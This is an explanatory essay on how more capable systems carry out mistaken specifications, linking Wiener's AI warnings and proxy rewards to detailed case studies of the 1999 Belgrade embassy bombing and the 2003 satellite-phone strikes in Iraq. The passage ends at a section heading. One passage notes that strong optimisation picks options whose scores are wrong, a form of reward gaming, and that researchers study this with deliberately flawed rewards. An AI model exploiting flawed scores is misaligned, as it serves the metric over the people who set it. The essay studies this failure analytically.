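# Precise execution of mistaken objectives: how capable systems amplify errors in the data they are given

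## What it means to execute a mistaken objective precisely

A person or machine can go wrong by carrying out a sound instruction badly or by carrying out a mistaken one well. Suppose one crew aims a bomb at an ammunition depot and it lands in the field next door. Another crew's bomb lands exactly on its aim point, a clinic that the planners mistook for an ammunition depot. Better guidance would have put the first bomb on the depot, but it would not have helped the clinic. With worse guidance, the second bomb might have missed and the patients might have lived.

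After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Hamre, then US deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the bomber crew "did exactly what it was told to do" (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). AI systems can fail in the same way, because they act on records, labels and rewards from people, which may be wrong. A system's *specification* is everything that directs what it does: the purpose, the description of the goal, the records that link the description to a particular thing in the world, and the order. A more capable system meets its specification more reliably, even when the specification is mistaken. Whether this makes the mistake worse depends on where in the specification the mistake lies and on what the extra capability consists of.

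### From purpose to act

Suppose a commander's purpose is to stop shells from reaching the enemy's guns. The staff turn that purpose into a description of something they could strike, the depot that supplies the guns. An analyst looks for a place that fits the description and finds a database record that puts the depot in a walled compound at the edge of a town. A colleague measures the coordinates of the compound's largest roof. A crew loads the coordinates into a weapon, which flies to them.

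Each step loses information. Nobody can tell from the coordinates alone whether the compound is a depot. Each person can check their own work against the previous step, for example by confirming that the coordinates match the roof in the picture, but nobody checks the record against the compound itself. The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy, the distance between its aim point and where it lands, covers only the last step. The *location error*, the distance between where the record puts a target and where the target is, arises earlier. If the record is off by 300 metres and the weapon by 3 metres, the bomb lands about 300 metres from the depot, and a new weapon that errs by only 1 metre will not noticeably change that.

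The chain has the same structure in a learning system. Its designers have a purpose and describe success with a score or reward. Labelled examples or documents take the place of the target record, and a prompt or training run starts execution.

Specifications fail in three ways. With a *wrong purpose*, the aim is bad, as when a commander orders the destruction of a town's waterworks to punish the residents, and every record about the waterworks is true. With a *wrong proxy*, the aim is sound but the chosen metric measures it poorly. A company that wants its support program to help customers might score the program on how quickly they end the chat, but customers who give up also end it quickly. With a *wrong fact*, the aim and the measure are sound but a record about the world is false, as when a dispatcher sends an ambulance to an address that the patient left last year. That address is a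 *stale record*, which was true when it was made but is false now. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a similar account of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, citing US officials who said that the site had counted as military years earlier.

Mistaken objectives and factual errors are treated separately because they need different corrections. Newer satellite images won't fix a bad objective, and a moral argument won't reveal that a patient has moved. The distinction is not always sharp, though. A radiologist who accidentally marks a healthy scan as cancerous has entered a wrong fact, while a hospital that labels a scan cancerous whenever the patient later had surgery has chosen a poor proxy. Both mistakes look the same in the finished dataset, and a system that learns from it will reproduce either.

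### Wiener's warning

In AI, the idea goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried more about machines' speed than their cleverness, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and criticism would then come too late to be useful.

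Wiener's famous sentence applies when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He wrote that whoever uses such a machine must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Norbert Wiener's examples are mostly of wrong proxies. He imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He also imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is only partly a case of a wrong proxy, because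 output was a fair stand-in for profit as long as people bought bottles. It became a bad one when the market changed and the program received no information about the change. Arguments about AI risk over the following half century are similar, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes the war-game passage because of that similarity.

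Taken literally, the warning covers only part of the problem. A targeting staff can be sure of its purpose, and right about it, and still destroy the clinic. Wiener came closer to that case when he described patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because no information about the position of their limbs reaches the brain. Likewise, the power to stop a machine is of little use to people who do not know that they should use it. Dealing with a wrong fact therefore requires examining how information about the world gets into the specification and who compares it with the world afterwards.

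### How a US target is made

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as turning a commander's objectives into actions against particular targets. Staff who lose sight of the objectives sink into "target servicing", merely matching available weapons to available targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page manual, sets out the detailed procedure. When the manual became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted its warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States. The manual is ten years old, and details will have changed.

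A target starts as a database entry with an identification number, a name, a code for the site's function and a location. In 2016 the database was the Modernized Integrated Database. A planning document on DVIDS, the US military's media service, gave spring 2025 as the expected start date for the database's successor, MARS. The coordinates in the entry only approximate the middle of the site, and certified analysts measure the exact aim points separately. The Joint Chiefs required the words "for reference only" beside the coordinates, but the function code has no such warning.

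Analysts use the entry to build a *target folder*, which contains a description of the site, the expected effect of a strike, the other harm it might cause, and the sources. The folder's basic data come from the database, so an error there carries over into the folder. When planning is not urgent, staff must recheck the folder's images every five years unless another rule sets a shorter interval. In a crisis, they must recheck the relevant images as quickly as they can before operations begin.

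The next step is *vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. They normally have ten working days to vote, or 48 hours if the command marks the request as expedited. In the manual's sample folder for an invented shipping company, for example, the imagery agency agrees to the target but points out that an "unidentified area" on a picture nearly four years old is a recreation area, and asks for it to be listed among the things a strike might harm.

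The Pentagon's guidance is inconsistent about how much vetting to do. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the importance of vetting was impossible to overstate, but allowed commanders to skip it at their own risk. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) makes vetting optional and advises against vetting everything, because this would overload the agencies and take effort away from the targets that most need it. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes commanders know beforehand which targets are doubtful, even though a stale record looks just like a good one.

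*Validation* is a separate step, in which operations officers and lawyers decide whether the target serves the commander's aims and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit a strike. They rely on the target's description, so a lawyer who reads that a compound is an ammunition depot gives an opinion about striking an ammunition depot. Staff also keep a *no-strike list* of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but the list covers only the places someone has added.

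Commands then pick targets from the validated lists, a board ranks them, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the result. Hamre said in 1999 that senior officers at this stage normally assumed the location was right. The order then goes to a unit, which makes one more check before the strike. Under *Support to Unit Level Targeting*, a U.S. Air Force instruction from June 2026, the unit's own analysts validate the geographic data and the choice of weapon and prepare folders for the aircrew.

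Many targets stay on a list for years before anyone strikes them, if anyone ever does. Under the 2016 standards, staff should keep watching listed targets but vet them again only after someone has observed a significant change in what the site is for, so a change that nobody observes does not trigger new vetting. As a backstop, each command sets a maximum age for the intelligence behind its targets, and a target that passes the limit should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. That looks like the best defence against stale records in the procedure, provided that staff re-examine the site itself and not just its file.

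The process has less redundancy than the number of steps suggests. The agencies that vet a target do have their own sources. But the folder draws on the database, the lawyers read the folder, and the approving officers see a summary of work that others have finished. Checks that look independent but draw on one source form a *circular validation*, and all of them will miss an error in that source.

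### Three senses in which capability amplifies an error

Suppose a system is acting on a wrong record, and the system improves. It may gain *reliability*, so that fewer of its attempts fail and fewer mistaken orders fail by chance. It may gain *volume*, acting more often on the same records. Or it may get better at *optimisation*, the search among many options for the one with the best score, and a thorough search tends to find options where the score is wrong.

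Reliability is the easiest to work out. In an invented example, a command holds 1,000 target records, 20 of which point to the wrong building, and strikes once on each record. If half of all strikes hit their aim point, it hits 490 correct buildings and 10 wrong ones, and misses the other 10 wrong buildings by luck.

| Wrong records | Strikes that hit their aim point | Right hits | Wrong hits | Wrong hits as a share of all hits | Right targets missed |
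|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 490 | 10 | 2% | 490 |
| 20 | 95% | 931 | 19 | 2% | 49 |
| 20 | 99% | 970.2 | 19.8 | 2% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 940.5 | 9.5 | 1% | 49.5 |

At 95% the number of wrong hits nearly doubles, from 10 to 19, but their share of all hits stays the same. If a share *w* of *N* records is wrong and a share *p* of strikes succeeds, there are *N*(1 − *w*)*p* right hits and *Nwp* wrong ones, so *p* cancels out of the ratio. More precise weapons therefore increase the number of wrong hits that bad intelligence causes, but not their proportion.

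Destroying a clinic is far worse than sparing a depot, but the number of wrong hits doesn't by itself determine whether better weapons help. Suppose a right hit does 1 unit of good and a wrong hit does *c* units of harm. The campaign's net value is then *p*(980 − 20*c*), where *p* is the weapons' reliability, so reliability changes the size of the total but not its sign. If *c* is below 49, the total is positive and better weapons increase it. If *c* is above 49, the total is negative at every level of reliability, and the sensible response is to stop striking on such records. Bringing back the old weapons would reduce the harm, but the campaign would still do more harm than good.

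Reliability does change the source of the remaining failures. A failure here is either a miss on a right target or a hit on a wrong building. At 50% reliability there are 500 failures, and wrong records account for 10 of them, or 2%. At 95% they account for 19 of 68, or about 28%, and at 99% they account for two thirds. As an organisation keeps improving its weapons, a growing share of its remaining failures will come from errors in its records.

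This affects what to improve next. Going from 95% to 99% adds 39 right hits and about one wrong one. Halving the number of wrong records at 95% removes 9.5 wrong hits and, if analysts correct the ten records rather than delete them, adds 9.5 right ones. On these numbers, leaving aside what either improvement costs, correcting records is better once a wrong hit is about three times as bad as a right hit is good.

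These calculations use made-up figures, and the 2% is not an estimate for any real database. The example also treats a miss as harmless, although a stray bomb may kill people in the house next door. Avoiding such deaths is a serious argument for precise weapons, and the table provides no evidence against it.

Increasing the number of strikes also leaves the proportion of wrong hits unchanged, provided everything else stays the same. Ten times as many strikes at 95%, on records of the same quality, give 9,310 right hits and 190 wrong ones. But other conditions may change. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired US general David Deptula recalled planners telling him that approval of a single target in Syria could take over 45 days in 2015. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described a US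 system, Maven, that condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, and raised the possibility of deadly errors at scale. If part of the lost time went on vetting, and vetting used to catch half of 40 wrong records in every thousand, then dropping it doubles the share of wrong hits from 2% to 4%. The added errors come from the lost check rather than from speed itself. Software might also speed up the vetting. Engineers at Palantir, which makes Maven, have demonstrated a program that combines several data sources to look for civilians in or near a proposed target, though a vendor's demonstration at a trade show is weak evidence of how it would perform in a war.

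Optimisation breaks this pattern, because searching harder can raise the proportion of errors even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the 1,000 records are now options with scores, and 20 worthless options mistakenly score higher than all the rest. Someone who picks at random gets a worthless option 2% of the time. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten random options gets one about 18% of the time, and with a hundred options the figure is about 88%. Someone who searches all 1,000 gets one every time. Wiener's war-game machine is dangerous for this reason, and researchers have since studied the effect by training learning systems on deliberately flawed rewards.

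The example is a worst case because it puts every mistake at the top of the ranking. If the 20 scores had been too low, a full search would never have picked those options, and better searching would have protected against the errors. So it matters whether the selection process favors errors. A command that works through its whole target list acts on wrong records at the rate they occur. A command that uses a program to rank thousands of sites by their resemblance to a command post, and strikes from the top, may act on wrong records more often, because a site can rank high by resembling a command post without being one.

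## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its government's violent repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The bombs killed three people and injured more than 20 staff. *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identifies the dead as the journalists Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying.

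The fullest explanations came from the US government. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, presented its findings in Beijing on 17 June as under secretary of state. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, gave almost the same account to a House committee on 22 July as head of the CIA, with Hamre beside him. They spoke for the organisations that had made the mistake, and China rejected their explanation, but they described in unusual detail how a wrong location passed several rounds of review.

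### How the CIA located the target

The air campaign had gone on longer than the Pentagon expected, and planners were looking for more targets. In March, CIA staff began to consider the procurement directorate as a target. The CIA normally advised the military on which kinds of targets mattered and left the coordinates to others. This time its staff put together a complete target package, including the coordinates. Tenet testified that they had no guidelines for doing so and that it was the only target the CIA nominated.

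A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by the media-watch group FAIR in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, traced the nomination to the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division. This small office tracked the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans. The CIA also had a Balkan Task Force, but it had not formally nominated any targets, according to the agency's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999).

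The analyst who worked on the package had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. In mid-April the analyst looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate, and the 1997 map had no street numbers. So the analyst used "intersection" and "resection", techniques that soldiers learn for estimating the position of a distant point from known ones.

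Pickering explained that the analyst first found three buildings with known addresses, the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The analyst then drew parallel lines from those addresses to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the street numbers along them. This works only if parallel streets have matching numbers in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. If one street starts its numbering two blocks further north than the next, every number carried across will be two blocks out. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade, and the method put the directorate about 300 metres from its true position, at a building that the 1997 map showed without a name.

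The bombs added almost nothing to that error. Pickering said they hit the building they were aimed at and no others in the immediate vicinity.

### Why the reviewers passed it

Three weeks passed between the analyst's work and the strike. The CIA held three meetings on the nomination, but nobody at them explained or asked how the analyst had found the building, so the package went out without any warning that the location was approximate. Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described the method. Tenet told the committee that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it." He admitted that he would have approved the package himself, assuming that people at the working level had already dealt with such questions.

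The CIA sent the package to the Pentagon and the US European Command at the same time to keep both informed, which seems to have made matters worse. Other national agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before it went forward for approval, but they never saw this one. The European Command received what looked like a finished product. According to FAIR's summary, the proposal looked more advanced than it was because the analyst had filled in a targeting form downloaded from a secure Pentagon computer.

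Military reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon then examined the target with some care, but did not ask whether the building was the directorate. They asked what the directorate contributed to the war, how best to attack it, and who else might get hurt. Hamre told the committee that they noticed a sports facility nearby and chose to strike at midnight partly so that the facility would be empty.

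Two of the checks might still have exposed the mistake. In one, the European Command compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with the entry in its database. They matched because an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made the government's maps, had created that entry for the same target using the same location, so the match did not show that the location was correct.

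For the other check, staff searched several databases for protected places near the coordinates. The Chinese embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old site, about four miles away. The list of forbidden targets could not correct the target database, because the staff who compiled them had not worked independently and both contained the old address.

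American diplomats had visited the embassy's new building, its address was in the phone book, and an intelligence report from 1997 mentioned it in passing. The address was still missing from the databases, for two reasons. First, according to Tenet, the staff built them "to catalog targets not non-targets" and gave priority to military sites, which could endanger US forces. Second, nobody had the job of reporting the move. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), a senior intelligence official answered "Anybody" when journalists asked who was responsible.

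Tenet knew about the general problem. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that in March 1999, two months before the strike, Tenet had issued a strategy paper calling for databases that were always accurate, not just updated in a rush when a crisis began. He testified that maintaining them was unrewarding work that managers often cut first when money was short.

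Satellite images did not reveal the mistake either. They showed no flags or seals, and an official at the May briefing said that the building fitted the general description of an administrative headquarters. Imagery analysts could confirm that its outline matched the map, but not who worked there. A senior intelligence official later told the *New York Times* that any imagery expert should have seen that it looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building. The images were weak evidence in any case because, as Hamre's comparison with an oil refinery suggests, office buildings in a city look much alike from above and are harder to identify than a refinery.

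For Pickering, the fault was "first and foremost" the method used to find the address. Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin" and argued that the misidentification would not have happened if they had contained the embassy's new location. Pickering's ranking is better, because the analyst's method created the error, while the outdated record disabled one of the few checks that might have caught it. A correct entry would probably have saved the embassy, but only because embassies were among the buildings the staff listed. If the same method had picked out a block of flats or a private company's office, even a perfect list of embassies would have made no difference.

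### The officer who doubted the location

One CIA intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one. His job didn't involve choosing targets, and he learned of the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the directorate a block away.

According to Tenet, the officer telephoned the military task force in Naples on Tuesday 4 May. He told an officer responsible for the target that he thought the location was wrong and was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the list of buildings to be bombed.

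He found that out when he returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May. The strike was set for that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, but got through to another officer in Naples, who told him the aircraft was already on its way. He said the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The officers in Europe said afterwards they took him to mean it was a different but still legitimate part of the directorate. Nobody told a senior commander, and the bomber carried on.

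FAIR's summary of the *New York Times* investigation starts the story earlier, eight days before the strike, when the officer told a NIMA official he had heard that the directorate was 1,000 yards south of the building in the package. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the officer and the analyst. NIMA later gave the officer six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate. A thousand yards is about three times the distance in the official account, and the difference remains unexplained. People interviewed by the House committee also remembered the calls differently. Its chairman, Porter Goss, attributed the outcome to "simple miscommunication".

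The people in Naples could have stopped the strike. Hamre testified that commanders gave lower-ranking officers the authority to halt an attack, though never to start one, and that officers used it several times during the campaign. But commanders expected a reason, such as evidence that a target might be on the no-strike list. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's work to report that when someone at headquarters asked the officer specifically about collateral damage, he could not state a concern.

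Collateral damage was the wrong thing to ask him about. An estimate of collateral damage covers the people and buildings around a target. It leaves out the people inside because the planners have already decided that the target is lawful. Once the building's identity is in doubt, that decision no longer applies to whoever is in it, and the estimate can't show how many civilians the bombs may kill. The officer's warning that this might be the wrong building was therefore serious, even though he had no idea that it was an embassy. The listeners in Naples apparently took it as a minor objection to how the building was labeled.

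Representative Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that a successful call would not have shown that the system worked. The officer heard about the target by chance, happened to remember an old report, and raised the matter on his own initiative. The reviewers responsible for checking the target did not have that information in front of them.

### Circular validation

Lindsay was a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war. In *Information Technology and Military Power* (Lindsay, 2020), he studied information practice, his term for how people in an organisation use their tools to keep its records consistent with the outside world. He blames the embassy bombing on "uncoordinated information practice in a tightly constrained operational environment", meaning that separate offices coordinated their work poorly under political limits that left little room for error.

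Lindsay calls what happened to the target "circular reporting". In Baker's summary of the book, each validation relied on the one before, and the growing set of supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while amplifying one error. In his journal at the time, Lindsay called the result "an immense error, perfectly packaged". The briefing slide for the directorate looked as well vetted as the slides for hundreds of targets that NATO struck without incident.

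The reviews amplified the error by increasing people's confidence in the location, which made it more likely that a crew would act on it. The size of the error did not change between April and May, when the location was still 300 metres off.

The value of additional reviewers depends on their sources. Suppose that 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that three people review each one and miss 20% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, 200 errors get past the first reviewer, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. But if all three check the targets against one database that contains the same errors, all 1,000 get through, and adding more reviewers who use that database would not help.

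Real reviews usually fall in between. If the shared database contains 100 of the 1,000 errors and the reviewers can catch the rest independently, about 107 get through: the 100 in the database, plus 0.8% of the other 900. A fourth reviewer with the same database cuts this only to about 101. If the fourth reviewer has instead lived in the city and judges the buildings from memory, the number falls to about 21, even if this person also misses 20% of errors, whether or not they are in the database.

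The same calculation explains Lindsay's illusion. If 2% of all nominations are wrong and reviewers never reject a good one, only about one approved target in 6,000 is wrong after three independent approvals. If the approvals all come from a database that repeats the errors, one in 50 is still wrong, though a commander sees three approvals in both cases.

The reviewers in 1999 also had a reason to trust the procedures. Pickering said everyone had gained confidence in them because many earlier locations had been correct. Hamre said the air forces attacked more than 900 targets, and he knew of no other that the staff had placed in the wrong building during target development. But other people had built that record using other methods. This package came from an office that was new to the work and used a technique nobody else in the campaign had used for precision targeting. The folder did not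 describe the technique, so reviewers could not tell that the record was a poor guide to this case.

### The remedies promised in 1999

The government promised changes to each part of the process. To correct the location error, Hamre proposed that target folders describe how analysts had located a target, and that standards be stricter for office buildings in cities than for large, unmistakable structures such as refineries. He told the committee that folders should also state how confident the analysts were, and that the Joint Staff would review every target nominated in Washington. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 rules on sources and aim points address the same weakness.

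Several other measures were meant to keep records of protected places up to date. American agencies would have to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. NIMA and the Defense Intelligence Agency set up a faster way to correct critical database errors, and the government issued new maps of Belgrade marking diplomatic and other no-strike sites. In future wars, the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. China could have supplied its embassy's address in 1999, but nobody had thought to look for the embassy.

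As a third group of remedies, Tenet wanted the CIA's station chief, the defense attaché and others with local knowledge to review and sign off on each target package for an urban area. Of the promised remedies, only this one directly adds a check independent of the databases, since such people can contradict a database from their own experience. It is also hard to do on a large scale. Hamre immediately pointed out that US forces had carried out 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, too many for such people to review individually. He and Tenet agreed that they should at least help compile the no-strike list. That would protect an embassy whose address had changed, but not an ordinary office that an analyst mistook for something else.

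The promise to maintain the databases was the least certain, because it depended on years of attention to work that Tenet himself had described as neglected. He said that no world map of every city would ever be entirely accurate. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report for the United States Intelligence Community* for 1999 called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current. Describing the method in each folder takes less sustained effort. It would have been useful in 1999 even with every database unchanged, provided that someone read the description and understood that the method was unsuitable.

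The CIA took disciplinary action in April 2000. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) reported that China again rejected the American explanation when it learned of this, and that a foreign ministry spokesman said US maps clearly marked the embassy.

### The claim that the bombing was deliberate

In October 1999 Britain's *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken* reported that the United States had meant to hit the embassy. According to the American magazine *In These Times*, the allegation was that NATO took the embassy off its list of prohibited targets after detecting that it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Three unnamed NATO officers told the *Observer* that the alliance knew about the relay in April. One intelligence officer, who monitored Yugoslav communications from Macedonia, said the signals had vanished for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Slobodan Milošević's residence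 on 23 April.

According to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, a NATO flight control officer in Naples contradicted the official account more directly, telling the *Observer* that the alliance's no-strike map had the embassy at its correct address. If so, the military's records did not all have the old site. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* quotes a further claim the *Observer* made in November, that the United States targeted the embassy because Željko Ražnatović, a Serbian paramilitary leader known as Arkan, was using it to send messages to his men in Kosovo.

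American officials had already denied that anyone attacked the embassy on purpose. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Tenet and Hamre whether they were totally confident that there had been no conspiracy, and both answered "Absolutely." Pickering gave two main arguments in Beijing. The first was that the United States wanted China's help at the UN Security Council to end the Kosovo conflict, and bombing its embassy was a poor way to get it. The second was that the errors arose in separate places, some as early as 1997, when nobody could have planned the strike. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a plotter would only have needed to know that the old address was in the databases, not to plant it there.

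The *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 officials for its April 2000 investigation and found "no evidence that the bombing of the embassy had been a deliberate act", though it called the official story a "bizarre chain of missteps". William Arkin, a former Army intelligence officer who had criticised the air campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch, told Salon (2000) that his sources had convinced him the bombing was a mistake. In *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American officers, although the accusations of a deliberate attack came from Europeans. The newspaper's investigation may have the same gap, since it did not identify any of its unnamed sources as European.

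Chinese officials had further grounds for suspicion. CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported that they thought the United States must have known where the embassy was. A week later, Schmitt (1999), in *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*, cited American officials and a Western diplomat who said the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers. China described all three as journalists. Even if the officials were right, the damage is weak evidence of intent, because five heavy bombs on one compound were likely to hit something sensitive. NATO also never bombed the real directorate. This seems odd if the target was important, but after 7 May the alliance had obvious reasons to avoid the area.

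If the *Observer* and *Politiken* were right, someone chose the embassy knowingly, and the story about the maps was invented to hide that. Their case depends on anonymous officers. The agencies that deny that the strike was deliberate have a strong interest in doing so, but the House committee's staff examined the original targeting documents, and the committee separately interviewed the officer who made the calls and those who received them. The official account also includes a warning from inside the CIA three days before the strike, which a cover story would probably have left out. An accident is the better-supported explanation, though the public evidence is not conclusive.

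## Strikes on Iraqi leaders located by telephone, 2003

Nobody told the reviewers in 1999 that the embassy's incorrect location was an estimate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners located some Iraqi leaders by their satellite phones. The phones' manufacturer had published the margin of error, but each bomb still had to be aimed at a single point.

The United States launched 50 air strikes on senior members of Saddam Hussein's government during the invasion, which began on 20 March 2003. According to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), none killed its intended target. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis were dead or in custody, but all had died, surrendered or been captured by American forces after the main fighting ended. Three Human Rights Watch researchers spent about a month in Iraq. They examined four of the strikes in detail and found that these had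 killed 42 civilians.

| Place | Intended target | Reported source of the location | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | An informant | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali") | Several sources, including an informant | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | A satellite phone, backed by an informant | About 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Saddam's half-brother Watban | Probably a satellite phone | 6 |

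The total number of civilians killed in all fifty strikes is unknown. Four bombings in al-Rashidiyya, north of Baghdad, killed 43 more civilians, but the researchers could not confirm that a leader was the target. Phones probably supplied the location in only two of the four cases, and the evidence that planners used them comes from press reports and an unnamed Defense Department official.

Most other bombing in the same war went much better. Nearly two thirds of the 29,199 bombs that American and British aircraft dropped were precision-guided, and Human Rights Watch found that strikes on fixed targets chosen in advance generally killed few civilians. Planners had months to study those targets. But the targets also could not move, and many were in areas closed to the public, so the extra time for checking does not fully explain the low number of civilian deaths.

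### From a circle to a point

The phones came from Thuraya, a company in Abu Dhabi, and contained GPS receivers that let American intelligence track them. Thuraya said the positions were accurate to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers 31,400 square metres, about four football pitches, and would include many homes in a district like al-Mansur.

A phone's position was known only to within about 100 metres, but a satellite-guided bomb needs a single target point. The obvious choice is the centre of the circle where the phone might be. The order then gives a latitude and longitude that look as exact as a surveyor's, and the weapon's settings cannot include the 100-metre uncertainty. Human Rights Watch concluded that planners had used the phone coordinates as the locations for attacks, and so had programmed precise weapons with imprecise positions.

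The coordinates also did not identify who was holding the phone. Human Rights Watch could only guess that intelligence staff matched callers to a library of voices. A Thuraya phone needs a clear view of the sky, so the caller must have been outdoors, and someone had to infer which house he had come from or gone into. The Iraqis may also have planted false signals. There is no direct evidence of this, but on 3 April US Central Command, which ran the war, ordered its troops to stop using Thuraya phones because the service might be compromised.

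A good informant could have made up for much of the error in locating a phone by naming the right house. Human Rights Watch accepts that planners looked for such confirmation, and at al-Mansur they reportedly had some. If an informant picked the building there, the phone's margin of error mattered less than the informant's mistake. The published evidence does not establish whether that address was bombed because of the phone location or the informant.

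### How the errors combine

If the location error and the weapon's miss are independent, the miss is as likely to carry the bomb towards the targeted person as away from him. Sometimes the two errors add up and sometimes they partly cancel. With *L* for the typical location error and *W* for the typical weapon error, the typical total is

√(*L*² + *W*²).

"Typical" here means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared distance. The formula follows from treating the errors as arrows **u** and **v** laid end to end. The squared length of the total is |**u**|² + |**v**|² + 2**u**·**v**, and the last term averages to zero when the bomb is equally likely to miss in any direction.

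The bombs at al-Mansur had a published accuracy of 13 metres, meaning that half should land within 13 metres of the aim point. If their scatter follows a bell curve, *W* is about 16 metres. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the phone's circle, *L* is about 71 metres. The larger error dominates the total because the errors are squared before they are added, and 71² is about 5,000 while 16² is only about 250. The square root of their sum is about 72 metres. A perfect bomb would reduce this only to 71 metres, while halving the phone's error would reduce it to 39.

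The chance of killing the person depends even less on the weapon's accuracy. Suppose the bomb kills everyone within 20 metres. It then covers (20/100)², or 4%, of the circle where the person might be. If the bomb lands 13 metres off, it still covers 4%. The chance drops only when the bomb lands more than 80 metres from the centre, because part of the blast is then outside the circle.

| Person is somewhere within | Half of bombs land within | Chance of killing the person |
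|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 13 m | 4% |
| 100 m | 3 m | 4% |
| 10 m | 13 m | About 74% |
| 10 m | 3 m | Almost 100% |

A more accurate weapon therefore helps a great deal once the target's location is well established, but very little before then. A larger weapon helps even with a poor location. Doubling the lethal radius to 40 metres raises the chance of killing the target to 16%, but it also quadruples the area of destruction and, in an evenly populated district, kills four times as many bystanders.

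Leaving out the uncertainty also distorts the legal judgement. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A planner who treats a 4% chance of killing a leader as a certainty overstates that advantage by a factor of 25. If each strike killed 18 civilians, as at al-Mansur, killing one leader would take an average of 25 strikes and 450 civilian deaths. Any strike expected to kill more than thirty civilians reportedly needed the personal approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. But that limit applied to each strike separately, so none of the 25 would have reached it.

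All these figures depend on the person being somewhere in the circle. If the chance of that is only 50%, the 4% figure falls to 2%. Iraqis near the four sites repeatedly told the researchers that they did not believe the intended targets had been there.

The fifty failures do not show whether poor coordinates or empty houses were the worse problem, because either would produce the same run of failures. Each strike's chance of success was probably very low. If every strike had an independent 10% chance, fifty failures in a row would happen in about one in 200 such campaigns. With a 4% chance each, they would happen about 13% of the time.

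### Garlasco's account

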